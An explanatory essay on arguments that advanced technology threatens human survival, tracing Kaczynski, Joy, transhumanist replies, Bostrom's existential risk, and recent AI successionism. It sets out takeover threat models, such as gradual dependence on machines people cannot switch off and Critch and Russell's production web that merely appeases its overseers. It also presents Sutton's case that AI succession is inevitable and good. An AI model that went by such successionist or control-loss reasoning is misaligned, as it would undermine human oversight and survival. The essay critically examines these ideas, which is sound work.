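# Arguments that advanced technology threatens human survival, and the transhumanist replies

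## The dispute and the people in it

Since about 2000, critics of technology and transhumanists have argued over whether continued technological progress could end the human species or leave it at the mercy of its own machines. The best-known critics are Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who became a terrorist, and Bill Joy, a computer scientist. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits of lifespan, intelligence and body. Most of the transhumanists who took part in the dispute accepted that the dangers were real but denied that giving up the technology was the way to deal with them.

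In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a forecast in which people gradually merge with their computers, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted a passage about people who come to depend so heavily on intelligent machines that they cannot turn them off. The book did not reveal until the next page that Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had written it. Joy had read the passage in a preprint, and it helped lead him to write *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in the April issue of the magazine *Wired*. The issue was out by 17 March, when The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* recommended the essay and complained that sensationalists had seized on the Unabomber quotation. On 7 May the philosopher Max More gave the transhumanist answer in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

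### How Joy came to write his essay

In the autumn of 1998 Joy was sitting in a hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness. Kurzweil, who had spoken at the same conference, came over and resumed an argument he and Searle had begun on stage. Kurzweil said that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. (Even if Searle was right, his objection does little to remove the danger, since a machine need not be conscious to displace people.) Joy had until then thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but now a man whose inventions he admired was presenting them as a near-term prospect. When Joy read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, he felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

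The passage by Kaczynski troubled Joy most. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He thought the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning. He began handing the book to friends, letting them read the passage, and watching them discover who had written it. Around the same time, he found similar ideas in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to succeed humanity. Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement Joy respected more than anyone's, told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

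Advances in hardware seem to have turned Joy's unease into urgency. Until 1999 he had thought that Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, might run out around 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules replace etched transistors, had become practical. Joy concluded that progress could continue for another thirty years, and that by 2030 people could probably build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He was wrong about the method, since manufacturers still etch transistors in silicon, but computing power did keep growing. He grouped the technologies that worried him as GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (including AI). He observed that, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves.

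The Register doubted that a robotic world was possible in anyone's lifetime and pointed to the relative failure of AI so far. That objection was reasonable in 2000 but looks weak now. In his Extropy Institute reply, More first complained that Joy had ignored twelve years of transhumanist writing about these dangers. The complaint was exaggerated, since Joy quotes two of the writers whom transhumanists most admired. More also misread Joy, naming Moravec instead of Searle as a participant in a conversation Joy described.

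### The critics and the transhumanists

Kaczynski taught mathematics at Berkeley before he began a 17-year bombing campaign that killed three people and wounded many others. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published his manifesto under duress in 1995, hoping to end the campaign. His brother read it and suspected that Kaczynski had written it. Kaczynski later argued from prison, in a 2011 essay and a 2016 book, that the technological system would destroy itself. He died in 2023.

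Joy co-founded Sun Microsystems, a maker of computers and software, and was its chief scientist when he wrote. He had earlier created the text editor vi and software that grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He insisted that he was no Luddite, and his record makes that hard to dispute.

Kurzweil became known for inventing the first reading machine for the blind. He expects people to absorb computing into their bodies and minds, so that they never face a separate race of machines. Joy reports that Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving, adding that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

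Moravec, who helped found a large robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, doesn't fit neatly into either camp. Transhumanists read him and invited him to give the keynote at the first Extropy Institute conference in 1994, yet he held that biological humans would probably lose out to superior machines. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a history from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports that his keynote described how robots would inevitably supersede people.

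Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the first book-length treatment of nanotechnology, describes machines that build products molecule by molecule. It has a long section on dangers as well as hopes. That same year, Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for the technology. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley maintained that such non-biological assemblers are impossible. Bostrom (2005), in *A history of transhumanist thought*, replied that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, though he conceded that nobody could say how hard the machines would be to build.

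More, born Max O'Connor, moved from Britain to California and chose a surname that expressed his wish to keep improving. He and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and the circle around them became known as the Extropians. Their politics were at first strongly libertarian, which helps explain More's reaction to a proposal for worldwide limits on research. According to Bostrom's history, many people in the mid-1990s first encountered transhumanist ideas through the institute's email list.

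Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British thinker David Pearce in 1998, partly to make the movement academically respectable. His *Existential Risks* (2002), published while he was at Yale, catalogues ways humanity might perish. He had tried out the catalogue at a Foresight Institute gathering, as he mentions in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. He later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

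That catalogue shows that the two camps differed little about the facts. Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the causes of sudden extinction, with badly programmed AI and engineered disease not far below. Two years after Joy's essay, a leading transhumanist had therefore singled out all three of Joy's technologies. Transhumanists did not all agree on the ranking, since More had called genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with the other two.

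### Four terms

Definitions of transhumanism differ in ambition. More's 1990 definition, which he repeats in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), covers philosophies of life that seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. The later *Transhumanist FAQ* refers to fundamentally improving the human condition, above all by ending ageing and greatly enhancing people's mental and physical capacities. Both essentially express the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. Neither requires the belief that progress is safe or inevitable, and More expressly rejects that belief.

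In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that, if realised, "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom counts the first atomic test in 1945 as the first man-made existential risk, because there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but he holds that people have to act on the probabilities as they see them at the time.

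A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, since designing machines is intellectual work. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In his history, Bostrom credits Good with the first clear statement of this argument. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Transhumanists have never agreed about this. Some think it likely, and others expect AI to bring no very sudden change.

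AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, or what is good for people. Bostrom described the problem in 2002, before the phrase became common. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. By 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent scholar, was trying to work out how to program a human-friendly AI. Bostrom counts him among the transhumanists most concerned with such risks. Yudkowsky argued that simple rules, such as the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, would have deadly unintended consequences.

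### Two complaints about technology, and their forerunners

Some critics object to what technology does to freedom, dignity or wild nature, whether or not it threatens human survival. Kaczynski makes mainly this kind of objection in his 1995 manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. He grants that industry has lengthened lives in rich countries, but argues that it has made those lives unfulfilling, subjected people to indignities and severely damaged the natural world. He fears that the industrial system could survive and permanently reduce people to cogs in it. The bioethicist Leon Kass and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, whom Bostrom classes as "bioconservatives", share the concern with dignity but draw far milder conclusions. Kass fears that mastery over human nature will make things such as work, sex and the life cycle meaningless, and Fukuyama fears that enhancement will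 destroy whatever in human beings grounds their equal rights. Bostrom remarks that bioconservatives worry more that the technology will succeed than that it will fail.

Joy shared some of these worries, but his main fear was that people would die out. He credited the Industrial Revolution with immeasurably improving everyone's life. The distinction between extinction and the other worries matters when judging the replies, because a vaccine against an engineered plague would answer part of Joy's case but none of Kass's. Kaczynski eventually made both complaints, since his later writings on self-destruction concern survival in a way that most of the manifesto does not.

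Both complaints have a long history. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper the letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, claiming that machines were evolving as animals do and would one day enslave mankind. He later worked it into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in 1954 that technique, by which he meant the pursuit of efficient methods in every field, had come to follow its own logic and escaped human direction. In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician von Neumann (1955) argued that the danger came from the earth's limited size. Human reaction times and habits stay much the same, so people had mostly used faster machinery to run larger operations in the same time, over ever wider areas. By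 the 1950s those areas were approaching the whole globe, leaving no room to absorb the strain. The only safeguard he could offer was a long run of small, correct decisions, in a passage reproduced in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*. Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine he cannot interrupt must be certain that he has given it the purpose he really wants.

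### The arguments in outline

There are three main arguments that advanced technology threatens human survival. People may gradually hand their decisions to machines for convenience, until they depend on machines they can no longer overrule or switch off. Competing firms and states may have to take risks that endanger everybody, because rivals who take those risks overtake those who hold back. And technologies that require only knowledge, not rare materials or large facilities, may let a small group or a single person cause mass destruction.

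Kaczynski called for a revolution to bring down industrial society. Joy proposed relinquishment, in which humanity would stop developing the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The transhumanists replied that defences can keep pace with the dangers, provided that open societies develop the technology faster than those who would misuse it. They also replied that during any delay, disease and ageing go on killing people whom the relinquished technologies might have saved.

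## What it would mean for humanity not to survive

Critics and transhumanists often mean different things by survival. An author who predicts the end of humanity may mean that everyone will die, or that machines or altered descendants will replace human beings. The prediction may also mean that people will live on but lose control over what happens to them, or that they will have no freedom or anything worthwhile to do, though perhaps they will be comfortable. A single future could combine several of these outcomes, and most of the authors move between them without saying so.

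### Who expects which outcome

In the 1995 manifesto, Kaczynski bases his main complaint, about lost freedom and dignity, on what he calls the power process. He argues that people need goals that take effort, that they need to reach at least some of them, and that most need some autonomy in doing so. He imagines a man who can have anything by wishing for it, and who enjoys himself at first but then grows bored and demoralised and may end up clinically depressed. Machines that did all the work would put everyone in a similar position. In the mildest future Kaczynski describes, a soft-hearted elite meets everyone's physical needs, supplies wholesome hobbies and "treats" the discontented. The people may be happy, but he thinks they will have sunk to the status of domestic animals. In the harshest, a ruthless elite exterminates everyone else but itself survives. He says that to many people, himself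 included, freedom and dignity matter more than a long life.

In paragraph 177 of the manifesto, Kaczynski predicts that humans will be replaced. He writes that within a few centuries neither the human race nor any other important organism is likely to exist as we know it, because once genetic engineers start modifying organisms, they have no reason to stop at any particular point. This could happen without anyone dying early. Citing the manifesto as a prediction of extinction reads into it an argument he made only later, in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (Kaczynski, 2011), that biological ruin is nearly certain. He bases that argument on self-propagating systems, by which he means anything that tends to promote its own survival and spread, such as an organism or a wolf pack.

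Joy fears that humanity could be driven extinct by an engineered plague or by grey goo, self-copying molecular machines that would consume the biosphere. He also fears a robotic "replacement species". He complains that estimates of the risk of extinction, such as the philosopher John Leslie's figure of at least 30 percent, leave out many horrid outcomes short of extinction.

Some people now regard losing control to AI as a good outcome compared with extinction. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo found such views common in San Francisco, but had spent only three weeks there.

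People could lose their sense of purpose even if the machines were kind. The essay *Varieties of doom* suggests that people who accuse AI of ripping off human work are often hiding a worse fear, that machines will outcompete them. It imagines a machine that paints, composes and governs better than anyone and uses those abilities to serve everyone. Such a machine would leave people much like Kaczynski's hypothetical man, who can have anything he wishes for and becomes bored and demoralized.

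### Joy's strangers and Moravec's heirs

The extropians had noticed the ambiguity before most of them had read Joy. *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), posted to their email list on 13 March, distinguished the end of "humanity as we know it" from the end of all minds that resemble human ones. No extropian wanted grey goo or a lethal mistake in biotechnology. But members of the list accepted that humanity might change greatly within a century and might even cease to be biological, which many other people would consider no better than extinction.

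Ray Kurzweil had described how people might gradually replace themselves with machines by "downloading" their consciousness, a process now usually called uploading. Danny Hillis had said he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Bill Joy doubted that a downloaded person would still be himself, or even human. He thought it far more likely that a robotic existence would be unlike a human one in any sense people understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

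Joy gives little argument for this. He points out that engineers overestimate their design abilities, and that he had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable. That is a good reason to expect a botched copy, but it doesn't show that a successful copy would be someone else. In his reply for the Extropy Institute, Max More reasonably called Joy's comments about losing our humanity "frustratingly offhand".

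Moravec called robots our "mind children". According to a contributor to the extropians' list, he thought it would be no more tragic for them to succeed us than for our biological children to do so. The contributor added that few people would fight their own children fiercely to avoid being pushed off the earth early, so hostility to mind children sounded like "mindless genetic programming".

Moravec's comparison of robots to children is flawed. Most parents hope their children will outlive them, but they would certainly resist children who tried to kill them. Ordinary inheritance also leaves room for brothers and sisters, whereas Moravec expected robots to displace biological humans. His analogy might console the last generation of a species that was dying anyway, but it gives nobody a reason to accept an early death.

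More disliked what he called Moravec's "apartheid of human and machine" and hoped that people would absorb the new technology into themselves. He also questioned whether survival should be the goal. Joy had quoted Friedrich Nietzsche on the dangers of the "will to truth" as a warning, but More replied that Nietzsche liked the danger. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the most cautious people ask how man may be preserved, while Zarathustra asks how man shall be overcome. More suggested that the "overman" could be the transhuman who emerges when biology and technology merge. He concluded that mere survival is ethically and spiritually inadequate, and that relinquishment, even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, might not be the right choice for those who value the free search for knowledge and the drive to transcend their limits.

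More's reply persuasively corrects Joy's reading, but it is a weak reason to risk extinction. Extinction would end the search for knowledge, so anyone who values that search has to care about the odds. And although a person may risk his own life for something he values more, extinction would also kill everyone who would have refused the risk. More's point works better as an objection to a future in which humanity is safe but can never develop further. Here he resembles Kaczynski, who also values something above staying alive but draws the opposite conclusion about technology.

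### The argument that replacement need not be a loss

The reasoning behind the transhumanist attitude goes roughly like this:

1. What matters about human beings is their minds and what those minds value, such as knowledge and love.
2. Minds, and what they value, can continue in another kind of body.
3. If everything that matters continues, the end of the biological species is not in itself a loss.

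It follows that replacing biological humans would not necessarily be a loss, even if most of the ways machines might replace them would be terrible.

Kaczynski would reject the first premise. His ideal is wild nature, which for him includes the aspects of people that organised society does not regulate. By that standard, an engineered mind has lost its wildness, however happy it is. A reader commenting on the essay *Alignment and succession* raises a milder doubt. The commenter would be elated if a certain improved forest existed somewhere, and would give up many poorer forests for it, but would not replace every forest on earth with it, because variety has value too. By the same reasoning, one could welcome machine minds alongside human beings but object to machine minds replacing them.

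The second premise could mean that the same people go on living in new bodies, or only that minds of a valuable kind go on existing. Three imaginary cases help separate these claims.

Suppose that surgeons replace one neuron in a woman's brain with an electronic device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. She notices nothing. They continue, one neuron at a time, until none of the original cells remain. She does not seem to die at any step, and she keeps her memories and her character. This is the best argument for the premise, but it has two weaknesses. Many small steps can add up to a large change, as a man can go bald one hair at a time. Her reports also prove little, because the devices would make her say that she felt fine whether or not she felt anything.

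Philosophers disagree about whether she would. Harris (2022) recounts in *The History of AI Rights Research* that Searle argued in 1980 that a machine might appear to understand something without understanding it, and later asked whether a simulated mind is more than a model of one. Daniel Dennett answered that human beings are already "robots made of robots made of robots", so a machine could in principle be conscious. If Searle is right, the patient's experience might fade while her conversation stayed the same, in which case Kurzweil's route to immortality would slowly kill her.

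Even if Dennett is right, the neuron case supports only part of what transhumanists want. The devices preserve the woman because they do exactly what her neurons did. Transhumanists also want to make people far more intelligent, and once the devices begin to do new things, Joy can ask again whether the woman is still herself. Gradual enhancement might resemble growing up, which people survive, but the neuron case alone can't show how much a person could be enhanced and still be the same person.

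Now suppose that a machine destroys a man's brain by scanning it, and a computer runs an exact copy. The copy remembers lying down and believes that the transfer worked. But if the scan had left the brain unharmed, there would be two of them, and the man on the table would probably not agree that he had moved into the computer. Killing him doesn't make the copy any more him. He seems to die, and someone very like him carries on. If everyone were copied in this way, humanity might keep its knowledge and friendships and so lose little, even though every person had died. The procedure is easier to defend for someone who is about to die anyway. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reports that Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, has signed up with a start-up to have his brain digitised when he dies. He risks little, because he would otherwise die without leaving a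 copy.

The last case is a civilisation of machines that calculate, build and spread to other stars but experience nothing. Here the argument fails by its own standard, since nobody is left to know or love anything. The British cosmologist Martin Rees accepts that the machines would have to be conscious. Faggella interviewed him in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* about his belief that humanity is a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. The case for stepping aside depends largely on whether the machines are conscious, and no one has a reliable test for that. In 1960 the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking whether it was a person. That would not work for today's language models, which learn from human writing and could repeat what people say about their feelings without having any. Handing over the world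 before anyone can tell whether machines are conscious would risk losing everything of value.

### How Bostrom's definition sorts the outcomes

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk fits this reasoning closely, because it concerns the survival and potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and does not mention *Homo sapiens*. If people gradually became posthumans who led rich lives, Bostrom would count that as survival, even if no biological human remained. But he would count a takeover by unfeeling machines as a catastrophe, because the potential for anything worthwhile would be gone even though intelligence of a sort continued. His solar-system calculator, which came from Earth and is extremely intelligent, is an example of such a catastrophe.

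The definition also classifies some futures in ways that Joy would find strange. A humanity that lived in good health for a million years, but had permanently given up the means of developing further, might have suffered an existential catastrophe. Whether rule by a benevolent AI is one would depend on what people could still become under it. Applying the definition requires a moral judgement, mostly about what counts as "potential", so two people who agree on every fact about a future may still disagree about whether humanity survived in it.

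### The dispute over AI successors

Richard Sutton has recently joined this dispute about values. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards and penalties. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet* reports that he has since co-founded a laboratory in Toronto to build agents that learn continuously from their surroundings. He welcomes the arrival of the kind of mind he is trying to create.

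At a Toronto conference in 2023, Sutton said it was arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton proposed regarding some AIs more as citizens than as tools, except for systems such as self-driving vehicles. He thought it unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and said people should not resist the rise of machines that might become their successors. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends meeting this future with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

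He gave his fullest argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AIs, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

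Patel accepted all four steps, but the last is doubtful. The cleverest people do not run most countries, and how much power a mind gains depends on what it wants and what others let it have. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that succession was good. Sutton admits that some possible outcomes are bad, but he is optimistic because he thinks designed minds would be a new stage of the universe, comparable with the appearance of stars, planets and life, and that their makers would understand them as parents have never understood their children. Today's systems fit this description poorly, because engineers train them on data instead of specifying how they think. Patel objected that people do not fully understand what they are building.

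Sutton also says that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as something alien. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is a question of fact. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson (2026) argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is any later thing that an earlier one causes to resemble it. He says that human evolution has long worked mainly through culture, which AIs are inheriting, so they are literally our descendants. But he allows that if you kick some pebbles and they set others rolling, those others are descendants too by this definition, which suggests that the word has lost its moral force. He says that the descendants most worth indulging are, among other things, those that least hurt other descendants. An AI that drove out people's children would fail this test. A reader of his essay objected that people care about particular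 human beings and about humanity, not about descendants as such.

Kinship would not settle the question in any case. Patel pointed out that nobody would hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were human. He compared AIs to children whose parents teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but do not choose their careers. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on universal values, but he said that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people who did not want it would have no way to refuse.

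Others question whether the successors would last. The LessWrong essay *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* argues that an AI might be able to destroy humanity but lack the traits it needed to flourish afterwards, in which case all progress would end. Destroying a civilisation takes less ability than sustaining one, and people have been capable of destroying theirs for decades. In a related passage quoted by Joy, Drexler had argued that grey goo replicators that wiped out life might be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable.

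Jan Kulveit, a critic of successionism, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the idea appeals to people because the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and a belief spreads easily if it presents the replacement of humanity as something other than a catastrophe. This may be true, but it doesn't refute Sutton, since a comforting belief can be correct. The extropian who blamed resistance to mind children on genetic programming made the same kind of argument from the other side, and it didn't show that the resistance was mistaken either.

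The old division between Moravec's heirs and Kurzweil's merged humans also persists. In 2017 Altman wrote that people could either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade out, or find a way to merge with it, which he has called the best scenario. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI, called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

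Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns against treating merging with AI as the safe alternative to being replaced by it. Some people want AIs to displace humanity and others want to become posthumans themselves, but Torres thinks either plan would end the biological species. Advocates of coexistence expect ordinary humans to live alongside posthumans. Torres finds this implausible, because the humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted. This assumes posthumans would keep only what was useful to them, which may not be true if they had inherited human values.

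A newsletter essay from the research organisation Forethought proposes a bargain in which present human values would govern nearby space, while AIs used distant regions to produce as much value as possible. Both sides might gain, but once the AIs were far more powerful, people would have no way to enforce the deal.

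## The argument that people drift into dependence on machines

The passage that troubled Joy comes from paragraphs 172 to 174 of the manifesto. Kaczynski tries to show there that machines could end up running the world even if none of them rebelled and nobody decided to put them in charge. He asks the reader to suppose that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people do. If people then let the machines make their own decisions, the argument goes roughly like this:

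1. Machines make better decisions than people do.
2. People like the results, so they leave more and more decisions to the machines.
3. As society grows more complex, people become unable to make the decisions that keep it running.
4. By then they depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide.
5. People who can neither make the decisions nor turn off the machines that make them must accept whatever the machines decide.

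It follows that the machines are in effective control, although nobody handed them power and they never seized it.

Kaczynski says it is impossible to guess how such machines would behave, and concludes only that humanity would be at their mercy, which need not mean that anyone dies. He also says that people "might easily" drift into this position, not that they will. Anyone who uses the argument as a forecast still has to show that each step is likely.

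Joy treated Kaczynski's passage as a case of unintended consequences and compared it with the overuse of antibiotics, which bred resistant bacteria. The comparison isn't very good, because resistant bacteria are an unwanted side effect, whereas in Kaczynski's story every machine may do just what its owners hoped, and people lose control through a series of steps that each seemed an improvement.

### How an optional technology becomes compulsory

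People who see the danger of delegating to machines may still find it hard to refuse. Kaczynski had already argued, in paragraph 127, that a technology gets harder to refuse as it spreads. His example is the car. People on foot could once go where they liked at their own pace. The first cars took away none of that freedom, and nobody had to buy one. As cars multiplied, governments brought in traffic laws, licences and compulsory insurance, and cities changed until most people no longer lived within walking distance of their jobs and shops. They then had to drive or take public transport, which gave them even less control over their movements than driving did. Even people who still walk have to stop often at traffic lights that mainly serve cars.

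Kaczynski thinks people come to depend on technology in general in this way. He says it would have been absurd to resist the telephone, which offered many advantages and no disadvantages. In his view, each invention looks desirable by itself, so there is never a good moment to refuse, yet together they leave distant officials, executives and technicians in control of the average person's fate. He adds that the process never reverses, because people who depend on an invention will give it up only for a more advanced one.

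He is right about the car, and probably about the smartphone, now that some banks and employers assume that everyone has one. But people sometimes give up a technology. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003 with nothing faster to replace it, which was easy because little else depended on supersonic flight. An invention becomes compulsory when people rearrange other things to suit it. That usually takes decades, and people can decide how far to take it. Some European cities have kept their trams and closed streets to cars, and many people there live comfortably without driving.

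In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a similar point about AI, using an image from a history of military technology. An invention opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. Kaczynski could accept this and still object that the first people to adopt a technology may leave everyone else with no choice.

### Whether the machines would be in control

For many years the easiest reply to Kaczynski was that computers would never be clever enough. In the mid-2000s a critic could fairly point out that no computer could converse as well as a bright toddler after half a century of work, but that is no longer true. The argument also only needs machines to be good enough at the decisions that keep society running for people to prefer leaving those decisions to them. Kaczynski assumes they must do everything better than people, which is more than the argument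 requires.

A better objection to Joy's use of the passage is that engineers can decide how machines behave. They might program a robot to work out by formal logic which actions its rules permit, and to explain its reasoning in plain English, so that people could check it before using it. On this view, people should fear what other people may do with robots, but have no special reason to fear the robots themselves. This approach might work for a robot whose rules somebody has written down, but it works less well for today's AI systems, which engineers train on data and cannot fully explain. The objection also leaves Kaczynski's argument mostly unanswered, because a society could lose control even to machines that all followed their rules.

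The claim that machines make "better" decisions needs more care than Kaczynski gives it, because it depends on who is judging. Suppose a city lets a program assign children to schools. The program fills places faster than the old office did and costs less, so the city considers it a success. It may also separate siblings or send shy children across town, but nobody measures that. In the first year, parents complain, and clerks who still know the job correct the mistakes. Ten years later, the clerks have gone, the schools have planned their buildings around the program's forecasts, and officials learn how well the program is working from reports it generates. They could still take the job back, but they would first have to notice that something was wrong and then train people to do the work.

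So people can reverse delegation for a while, but doing so gets harder over time. Kaczynski writes as if people would notice their dependence only at the end, but he gives no reason why they couldn't notice it earlier. His argument about the car does suggest why they might notice and still do nothing, since at every stage keeping the program would seem better than going to the trouble of replacing it.

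Dependence on a machine does not amount to being ruled by it unless people have also given up judging for themselves, or something is using their dependence. People already depend on electricity, and a year without it would kill a great many of them, yet nobody thinks that the electricity grid rules the world. The grid supplies power and leaves people to decide what to do with it. A machine that makes judgements determines the outcome, so its standards prevail over those of the people who accept its decisions. Its failures can also be harder to notice than a power cut, because a bad judgement can look just like a good one.

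In *TASRA*, the Berkeley computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) mention ants that feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest other food, and end up "enslaved" to protecting the trees. An acacia can use the ants' dependence without judging anything because natural selection has adapted it to do so, but nothing has adapted the grid to make use of people.

Kaczynski's claim that people would become unable to run society could mean that no individual could run it or that no group could. No individual can run a modern economy even now, but large numbers of people who each understand a small part of it can. His argument therefore works only if no organised group, however large, could run society. Growing complexity might cause that, as might a loss of skills like that of the school clerks.

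He also speaks of turning "the machines" off as if they had one switch. People who distrusted one machine could replace it with another, much as a city that depends on bus drivers can still dismiss a bad one. This would not work if all the machines shared a fault, or if the harm came from how they interact. In 2010, interactions between various companies' share-trading programs wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell doubt that this will always be possible.

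Critch and Russell tell a story about how such a situation might become much worse. Software that helps managers gradually takes over their jobs, and then almost every other job. Companies that keep human workers cannot match the prices of those that don't. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, and eventually form a self-sufficient "production web". At first people live better. Later, even the boards of these companies cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it, and the web begins to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the best ending, people shut it down but then suffer decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. In the worst, people and companies go to war, or humanity dies out before it can organise a defence.

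So even in this story, turning off the machines would not necessarily be suicide. But people may refuse to make a very large sacrifice almost as firmly as they would refuse to die. Critch and Russell point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with the regulators.

### The elite and everyone else

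Kaczynski thought that keeping control of the machines would not save most people. The average man might control his own car or computer, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. He admits that elites already control large systems, but he expects two changes. Better techniques would give the elite more power over everyone else, and the elite would no longer need other people's work, which would make the masses "a useless burden on the system". He imagines that the elite might exterminate everyone else, look after them as benevolent shepherds, or, if it were humane, use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out.

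Joy did not quote paragraphs 175 and 176, in which Kaczynski considers what happens if AI does not replace all human work. Machines would still take the simpler jobs, leaving less able people without work, while those who kept their jobs would need ever more training and have to become more docile. Or machines might do all the important work while people kept busy shining one another's shoes and driving one another around in taxis. Kaczynski calls this second outcome a thoroughly contemptible way for the human race to end up.

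After Ted Kaczynski died in 2023, the newsletter Pessimists Archive replied that the unemployment he predicted had not arrived, since more people had jobs than at any time in history. This is evidence against his claim, in paragraph 175 of his 1995 manifesto, that a growing surplus of workers was already visible. It is weak evidence against his case in which machines can do everything, because no such machines existed between 1995 and 2023. The newsletter also argued that strict regulation of AI would make control by a small elite more likely. That could well happen if only the largest companies could afford to comply. But leaving AI unregulated would not prevent it either, because those companies would still own most of the computers.

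The elite might not stay in control for long. A billionaire who owned a thousand automated factories would find it as convenient as anyone else to let the machines decide what to make and whom to trust. If Kaczynski's argument about drift applies to ordinary people, it also applies to the elite, and his two futures could be early and late stages of the same one.

### Joining the machines

Kurzweil's expectation that people will merge with their computers gave transhumanists a reply to this argument. In his Extropy Institute essay, More recommended what business strategists called "embrace and extend", in which companies such as Microsoft and Cisco adopted disruptive inventions and built on them instead of trying to suppress them. He thought humanity could not prevent non-biological intelligence from arising, but could extend itself to incorporate it. People would connect their bodies directly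 to sensors, displays and computers, and would build the new technology into their organisations. The faster and more continuously they did so, he argued, the smaller the risk that the technology would escape their control. People and machines would not come into conflict because the machines would "become part of us".

If this worked, it would block a crucial step in Kaczynski's argument. Society might keep growing more complex, but people's minds would grow with it, so people would remain able to run it.

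Half of More's proposal, however, looks much like the problem it is meant to solve. A company that builds AI into all its work has absorbed the technology in More's sense, but it has also become dependent on it in Kaczynski's. Building AI into organisations helps keep people in charge only if they can keep up with the machines, so the proposal relies mostly on linking brains directly to computers.

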